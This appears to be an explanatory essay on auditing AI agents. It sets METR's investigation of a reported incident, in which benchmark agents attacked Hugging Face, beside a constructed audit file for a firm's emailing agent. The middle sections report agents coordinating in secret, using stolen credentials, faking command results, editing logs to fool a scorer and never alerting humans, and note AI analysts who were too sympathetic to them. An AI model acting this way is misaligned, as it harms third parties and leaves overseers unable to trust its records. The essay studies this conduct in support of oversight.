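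Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do the same work. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. They have different specialities, so a regulator couldn't send a team that tests models' knowledge of biology to examine a mail gateway.

The fall in pollution probably also depended on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, and it fairly often punished violations it had evidence of. If an auditor told the document firm's clients about a missing grant, the clients could complain or leave, but they couldn't close the firm. So better auditing might produce more accurate reports without making the agents much safer.

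### The records METR received

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outside investigators' report at 91 pages and OpenAI's own at 37. Redwood Research also published a summary, but it covers the same joint investigation with METR, so it isn't a second outside check.

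Almost everything the investigators read came from OpenAI.

| Evidence | Who produced it | How METR obtained it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files | The agents, in a shared store for software packages | OpenAI copied the store on 20 July | Agents had administrator access by 19 July and might have deleted messages |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI selected them by searching for certain terms | Most lack some activity, and some contain false results |
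| Times of individual actions | METR, which estimated them from clock readings in the transcripts | OpenAI supplied 20 exact times for checking | The median error was about 12 seconds in a test, but the worst was about nine hours |
| Explanations of the data and the incident | Nine OpenAI researchers | Interviews at OpenAI's offices | They work for the company under investigation |

Hugging Face had its own records, which neither OpenAI nor its agents wrote. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These records weren't among METR's main sources, but METR found that its transcripts agreed with Hugging Face's public account that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

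### Transcripts for 30% of the attack

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested whether these were enough by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR matched only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later matched three more, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

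An auditor could run the same completeness test on the document firm's email log, using the gateway instead of the message board. The test worked for METR because it had a second record to compare with the transcripts. If OpenAI had supplied only the transcripts, the investigators would have had no good way to estimate how much was missing.

METR had already asked for more data on 3 August. It was willing to publish without the data if the report described the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. Later, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and it linked six of the other seven to an agent in the set. One miss in 100 is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence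 that these agents wrote more than 95% of the messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra transcripts also changed the findings. METR learned only on its last visit that agents had successfully falsified the results of some of their own commands. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had kept to its first decision, METR's published report would have lacked one of its most important findings for anyone who relies on agents' logs.

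### False results in genuine transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead, with no pause. METR found only small, obvious tests like this one, but acknowledges more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes, although they correctly suspected that these weren't the official record. METR found no sign that the agents had changed the official transcripts afterwards. The separate record therefore protected OpenAI against later edits but not against false results, because OpenAI's systems recorded whatever the agent's environment returned. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness when their modified harness reported a failed test as passed.

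The agents mostly aimed to deceive the scorer, the program that marks their answers. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. In all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack, but none did.

### AI agents as investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. In an early draft, one of them missed a large amount of data for a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

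The AI analysts could also be too sympathetic to the agents they were investigating. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

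METR found no evidence that its analysts had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using the same model gives the investigation a 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's components scale, and therefore a 0 overall. An agent's report on itself gets the same overall grade, although METR's investigation was much more informative, which supports Ghanem and Al-Bander's advice to publish all three grades. The components grade still matters because the finding of little deception towards people depends heavily on what GPT-5.6 Sol reported.

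### Where OpenAI's account differs

METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between their accounts isn't always independent confirmation. METR and OpenAI also give different reasons for the attack.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, and says they thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. But METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, often correctly, since the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the required way. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them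 for cheating.

As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could probably have submitted their answers and received credit without attacking anyone.

What the agents wanted affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents were after them, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks. METR's explanation relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that misled Anthropic when it investigated its own incidents. But the agents' actions also support the explanation, because most of the activity on the board in the day or so before the attack concerned ways to fool the evaluation.

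### What METR wasn't asked to check

The two accounts also cover different periods. OpenAI's runs from May through the company's response in late July. OpenAI limited METR to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data METR reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The scope of METR's review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

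This left out much of what an outsider would need to judge OpenAI's controls. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation, but those on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. They took the store offline and made changes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

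These admissions are more believable than praise because they make OpenAI look bad. But METR can't confirm them or say whether there were other warnings. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, though CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's lawyers on OpenAI's response.

The best outside confirmation of OpenAI's involvement came from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had reached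 the same conclusion from separate records, much as an auditor would match the document firm's grants with its deliveries.

OpenAI's claim about its commercial products may be right, but it has no similar outside confirmation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the normal ChatGPT setup. METR thinks the usual cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its scope.

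### Redactions and access

OpenAI limited METR's public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. METR paraphrased other quotations, marked where it had done so, and stated that the report had no unexplained redactions important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of text they haven't seen.

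On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about whether the result should be called independent. One argued that it shouldn't, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another thought it was much better than having only a report from OpenAI.

The critic is right that OpenAI had more power than METR. OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the data, and paid for the computing. The speed of the work also depended on OpenAI, which raised the limit on METR's use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI used this power fairly generously, but METR couldn't have required it to, and a company with more to hide might have stopped after the first 285 transcripts.

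### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work at Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Faculty's evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. METR had little of this access at OpenAI; it interviewed researchers but couldn't study how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

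The arrangement is weaker on financial independence. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture probably wouldn't meet.

The table compares these arrangements with the ones in Gujarat.

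| Audit | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? | Who receives or controls the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audit | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but rarely in any depth | The plant and the regulator both receive it |
| Gujarat audit under the new rules | Random assignment | A central pool | An agency that repeats 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator both receive it |
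| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, with free model access from OpenAI | OpenAI, which repeated one of the completeness tests | METR publishes it, but OpenAI can redact non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled |

Accenture's position is closest to that of an ordinary Gujarat auditor in who chose it and who pays it. Its evaluators won't necessarily write false reports, since their work is well funded and very public, unlike a $200 pollution audit. But the Gujarat results suggest that good access and qualified staff aren't enough to prevent false reports. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding haven't been settled. A partial solution would be for a second organisation to repeat some of Accenture's tests without warning.

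Working inside a company might also make evaluators less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may work with the same engineers for months.

Non-profits have similar ties, even when they refuse payment. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Banning all personal ties could leave very few qualified evaluators, so it is more practical to disclose the ties and have someone without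 them review the work.

Publication rights matter as much as access. METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and development. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the public summary, and METR approved the final text. The summary states that it doesn't assess whether the model follows its intended goals and limits. Without that sentence, customers could easily assume METR had found the model safe in general.

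These arrangements were still changing in early October 2026. METR was investigating Anthropic's containment incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into the industry. The commission can demand documents, while METR and Accenture have to be invited.

Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the direct payment, but if model access cost as much as METR's did at OpenAI, a non-profit would have to raise about $400,000 elsewhere or accept the access as a gift from the company it was investigating.

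## What a finished audit file contains

An audit file lets someone who took no part in a review follow it from the claim to the conclusion. The document firm reviews its email boundary every quarter. The file below is a constructed example for its April 2026 review, which tested the mail gateway in April and checked the records for March. Earlier months need a separate check because version 3 of the policy took effect on 1 March. The people, dates, version numbers and counts are fictional. The claim and the list of records follow the worksheet that Zhao and colleagues filled in for their example.

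### The file for the April review

| Field | Entry | False conclusion if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The firm told clients that "a person approves every external email". The review checked a narrower claim: every email with an attachment that the emailing agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March complied with the policy | The review covered emails without attachments |
| Policy | P-7, version 3, with a hash of its text | The emails complied with a stricter or later version |
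| Result | Contradicted | A firm that keeps such a thorough file must have passed |
| Components | Three agents on one model version; the harness; the authorization server and its staff directory; gateway 7.3, then 7.4 after the repair; hashes of the prompts, tool definitions and gateway rules | The results apply to whatever is running now |
| Records and writers | The harness writes the agent log, and the engineers supply it. The authorization server writes the grant log, and the identity team supplies it. The gateway writes the delivery log, and the IT department supplies it | Files that agree must come from separate sources |
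| Tests | Copy of the gateway: 8 attempts, 2 wrong deliveries. After the repair: 8 attempts, all as expected. Live gateway, before the repair: 1 forbidden attempt, refused | The gateway had always enforced the rule |
| Reconciliation | 400 deliveries: 397 with a matching grant, 1 violation, 2 undecidable. The agent log lists 399 of the 400 | The agent's log is a complete list of its emails |
| Exceptions and repairs | One violation, one control failure and one permission in question | The April repair also put March right |
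| Undecidable items | Two emails, each with the record that would settle it | Every email without a proven violation complied |
| Independence grades | Control 1, components 3 (people and a fixed program did the checking), evidence 1; overall 1 | Someone outside the firm confirmed the result |
| Expiry | The gateway tests lapse on 14 July 2026, or earlier if the gateway, its rules, the authorization server or the staff directory changes. The March result applies only to March | An old pass still describes the gateway |
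| Signatories | Helen Marsh, partner and policy owner, and Tomas Reuter, compliance reviewer, who could refuse to sign; 14 April 2026 | A program's output is a conclusion that someone will answer for |

The exceptions and undecidable emails need more detail, because a later reader has to know which of them the firm has dealt with.

| Item | What the reviewer found | Repair or next step |
|---|---|---|
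| Email to a press address, 6 March | The chat window logged a click, but the authorization server has no grant. An exemption in the gateway's rules let the email through | The administrator deleted the exemption, and a colleague repeated all eight tests |
| Second attachments | The gateway compared only the first attachment with the grant. Eleven emails in March had several attachments, and their grants covered all of them | The administrator installed gateway 7.4, and a colleague repeated all eight tests |
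| Access to every outside domain | P-7 allows it, but the agent's present task doesn't need it | Helen Marsh decides by 30 April |
| Email of 3 March | No surviving record contains a grant, and the firm lost an hour of the grant log that day | Undecidable: a backup of that hour would settle it |
| Email of 24 March | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account. The agent log has no entry, and the complete grant log has no grant | Undecidable: a gateway record of the program that sent it would settle it |

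The file must also state how long a grant lasts, which at this firm is 24 hours. Any grant made during the lost hour on 3 March would therefore have expired before the press email three days later. If grants lasted a week, such a grant could still have been valid, and the result for March would be undecidable instead of contradicted.

The email of 24 March can't have complied. Either the agent sent it without a grant, or a person sent it from the agent's account, which puts it outside the claim. The compliance rate for March is therefore between 397 out of 400 (99.25%) and 398 out of 399 (about 99.75%).

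### A weak file made of genuine documents

A firm in a hurry might instead hand over the text of P-7, a screenshot of the gateway's settings, a dashboard total and the agent's signed log. All four could be genuine. But P-7 was already in force when the agent emailed the press address, so its text doesn't show that anyone followed it. The screenshot might show a ticked box for "require grant" but not the exemption on another page, and no screenshot of the settings would have revealed that the software ignored second attachments. The log's signatures are valid, but it omits the email of 24 March. It also contains the click for the press email, which a reader could easily mistake for an approval.

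*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose that a task is finished and a separate program decides whether to accept it. Of 1,800 checks with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) succeeded. Nguyen and Tran explain that this percentage establishes little because they can't calculate what share of all tasks went through a check, one source produced 97.83% of the records, and the system classified only 17 events as production use. They publish a table of the claims their evidence does and doesn't support, which is more useful to an auditor than the percentage.

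### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for readers who only want to know whether an audit is possible and don't need a full file. The card is a short disclosure, similar to the model cards that developers publish with AI models. Five of its six questions correspond to Nian and colleagues' five conditions for an audit, and the sixth is about missing logs. Nian and colleagues give partial answers for AEGIS, the guard that intercepts tool calls. The last column adds answers for the firm.

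| Question | AEGIS | The document agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their arguments, output, time and policy decision | Emails, in two logs; opened files, only in the harness's log |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Approvals, refusals and deliveries, but not retries |
| Which policies can a program check? | Structural rules that the operator sets | P-7, but not "reveal nothing that identifies a client" |
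| Who was responsible? | The immediate caller and session, with only part of the chain above them | The approver and the sending account, but not always the program that used it |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same for the harness's log, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The gateway can replace a lost list of emails, but nothing replaces the grant log |

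Nian and colleagues want research papers and benchmarks to include the card, and marketplaces for agent skills to require it. Software frameworks could fill in part of the card automatically from their settings. They accept that some systems will have poor answers, but they want to rule out ambiguous answers.

The card describes what a system can record, so a firm could publish a good card and still lose its March logs. The card also doesn't cover who writes each log or whether a second log exists. A firm whose harness signs its own log can therefore give the best possible answer on integrity even if the log omits emails. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the card beside the claim, and their worksheet names the writer of each log, which the card omits.

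### The scope statement

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example in which software read web pages only up to a size limit. The hashes were correct but covered only the part before the cutoff. Signatures, outside witnesses and secure hardware would not have revealed that the rest was missing.

Comparing page lengths would be a poor substitute for hashing. In the measurements behind this example, 294 of the 298 pages whose hashes differed on a later visit had the same length.

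Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want a scope statement for every record that a conclusion depends on. They took the idea and the measurements from a paper by Hillier, whose company provides verification infrastructure. The firm's full statement for the delivery log, with a reason for each exclusion, might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Delivery log for March |
|---|---|
| Did the export finish? | Yes. It runs past the end of the month and includes the first delivery of 1 April |
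| Population | All 1,040 external emails that the gateway delivered in March from the emailing agent's and the invoicing script's accounts |
| Exclusions | 560 emails from the agent's account without attachments, because the claim doesn't cover them; 80 from the invoicing script, because it isn't an agent |

That leaves the 400 emails in the claim, about 38% of the population. Without the statement, a reader might assume 400 was the total.

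A record without a scope statement can still support a conclusion, but only about the part that somebody observed. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report what share of the important records have a scope statement. They keep this figure separate from the evidence grade because an export can be complete without being protected from alteration, and vice versa. To test the firm's statement, the reviewer should repeat the export and work out the exclusions again from the population.

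### Machine-readable results

A client with hundreds of suppliers will want software to read the suppliers' audit files. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a family of formats for such information from NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, a results file lists the controls the assessors reviewed, the parts of the system in scope, the tools the assessors used, and the start and end times of their actions. It can also contain an expiry date and the assessors' assertions. Each results file must refer to an assessment plan, so a reader can compare the planned tests with those the assessors carried out.

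The format separates observations, risks and findings. For the attachment fault, the observation would be that a test email went out with an unapproved second file. The risk would be that a confidential document could leave the firm in the same way, and the finding would be that the gateway didn't meet the requirement. A companion format, the plan of action and milestones, covers remaining risks and what the firm is doing about them.

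Some of the April file doesn't fit easily into OSCAL. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) applies OSCAL to a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system, adding 16 properties, including one for the reason behind a threshold. The paper's software marks each finding as satisfied or not satisfied, which leaves no obvious place for an undecidable email. The firm could add its own properties for undecidable results, scope and independence grades. But programs ignore properties they don't recognise, so a client's software might skip the fields that limit the conclusion.

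A file can also be valid and contain a wrong result. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their results against NIST's schema, which defines the fields and their form. In their table for the credit model, a fairness ratio between men and women passes with 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. Yet the rates they report for the two groups, 27.68% and 35.16%, give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The figures might come from different parts of the data. A schema can't settle that, because both ratios are perfectly good numbers. (The first author works for the company behind the software.)

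OSCAL also requires a new identifier and modification time whenever the content changes. These help software detect an honest update, but whoever edits the file sets both values. To make later changes detectable, the firm still has to give the file's hash to an outside party.

### Keeping less without losing the evidence

A log that lets an auditor check every email also reveals whom the firm's clients deal with. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the GDPR. They suggest remedies such as redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but haven't established which preserve enough detail for an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that evidence that rates higher on their scale requires keeping more records in a more durable form. They would protect only the records that a conclusion depends on.

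To check P-7, the reviewer needs only the time of each email, the sending account, whether the address was external, and whether the recipient and attachments match a valid grant with a named approver. The text of the email isn't necessary, and hashes of the attachments are enough.

The gateway and the authorization server can also replace each address with a token computed from the address and a secret key. If both use the same key, the reviewer can compare recipients without seeing the addresses. Chung and Badhe specify similar tokens for comparing security events across many devices, and change the key between comparison periods to make it hard to follow a recipient over time. A hash without a key would protect the addresses much less, because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

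Their specification also leaves small groups out of reports, since a few details might identify their members. It labels each observation as observed, missing or not collected, and doesn't count missing observations as safe. The firm could use the same labels to distinguish a field it chose not to keep from a lost hour of the grant log. Chung and Badhe collected no events, so the design is untested.

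Replacing addresses with tokens can hide information the reviewer needs. For 6 March, the reviewer would see an email without a grant but not that it went to a press address, so they might not connect it with the exemption. Someone other than the reviewer should therefore hold the key, reveal individual addresses when there is a reason, and log each request.

Deleting personal data is awkward if the log is a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The firm can keep addresses in a separate store and put only a hash in the chain, computed from the address and a random number. After it deletes the address and the random number, the chain still verifies, and nobody can test guessed addresses against the remaining hash.

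Retention periods have to be long enough for reviews and disputes. In this example, the firm keeps full logs for 12 months and the signed file, with tokens instead of addresses, for six years. It keeps the records of the press email and the two undecidable emails until it has resolved them. The law or a client's contract may require different periods. The file should state when the firm will delete the full logs, because after that nobody can repeat the match between deliveries and grants.

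### Who can see what

Security and trade secrets are also reasons to restrict access. The register of exceptions describes weaknesses that an attacker could use, and the attachment fault might affect every company with the same gateway software. The firm should tell the software's maker first and publish the details after customers have had time to update. The firm's prompts may also contain trade secrets, so it lists only their hashes. An auditor who later reads the prompts can use the hashes to confirm that they are the versions from March.

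| Reader | What the reader gets | What the firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, or an auditor appointed by a client | Logs, settings, prompts and test results, with individual addresses on request | Attachments, unless a finding depends on their contents |
| A client | The results and the log entries about its own documents | Other clients' entries, and the prompts |
| The public | A summary | Names of clients and recipients, and details of faults that attackers could still use |

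Because a redaction can hide an embarrassing result as easily as a client's name, the firm should mark each one, give the reason for it, and state whether any of them affects the conclusion. The reviewer should confirm that statement after reading the unredacted version.

### The public summary and how to check it

The firm's summary could be as short as this:

> In March 2026, our gateway delivered 400 external emails with attachments from the emailing agent's account. For 397 of them, we found an approval that met version 3 of our policy. One had no valid approval. We cannot decide the other two because we lost part of a log and could not identify a sender. Our claim that every such email complied was therefore false. We did not check 560 emails without attachments or 80 from an invoicing script.
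>
> In April, the gateway failed two of eight tests. After repairs, it passed all eight. These test results expire on 14 July 2026, or earlier if the tested system changes. We carried out this review ourselves, using logs that we could have altered.
>
> Helen Marsh and Tomas Reuter, 14 April 2026

A reader can check that the counts add up, that the test results haven't expired, and that the signatories hold the positions they claim. If the firm publishes P-7, the reader can also judge whether the policy is strict enough. A reader who compared the summary with the firm's website would see that the promise to clients covers every external email, while the review covered only those with attachments.

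Two published hashes would allow further checks. The first is a hash of the complete audit file. A client who later obtains the file in a dispute can check whether anyone changed it after the firm published the hash.

The second is the root of a Merkle tree containing the 400 deliveries, with a random number in each entry to keep anyone from guessing its contents. An outside lawyer who received a document from the agent in March can ask the firm for the matching entry and a proof that it belongs to the tree. If the firm can't provide them, its list may be missing an email. A few such requests would check the list against copies the firm can't edit. They wouldn't detect omitted emails whose recipients never ask, or show that the test engineer made all eight attempts. A client who wants to confirm the tests would have to send an auditor to repeat them.
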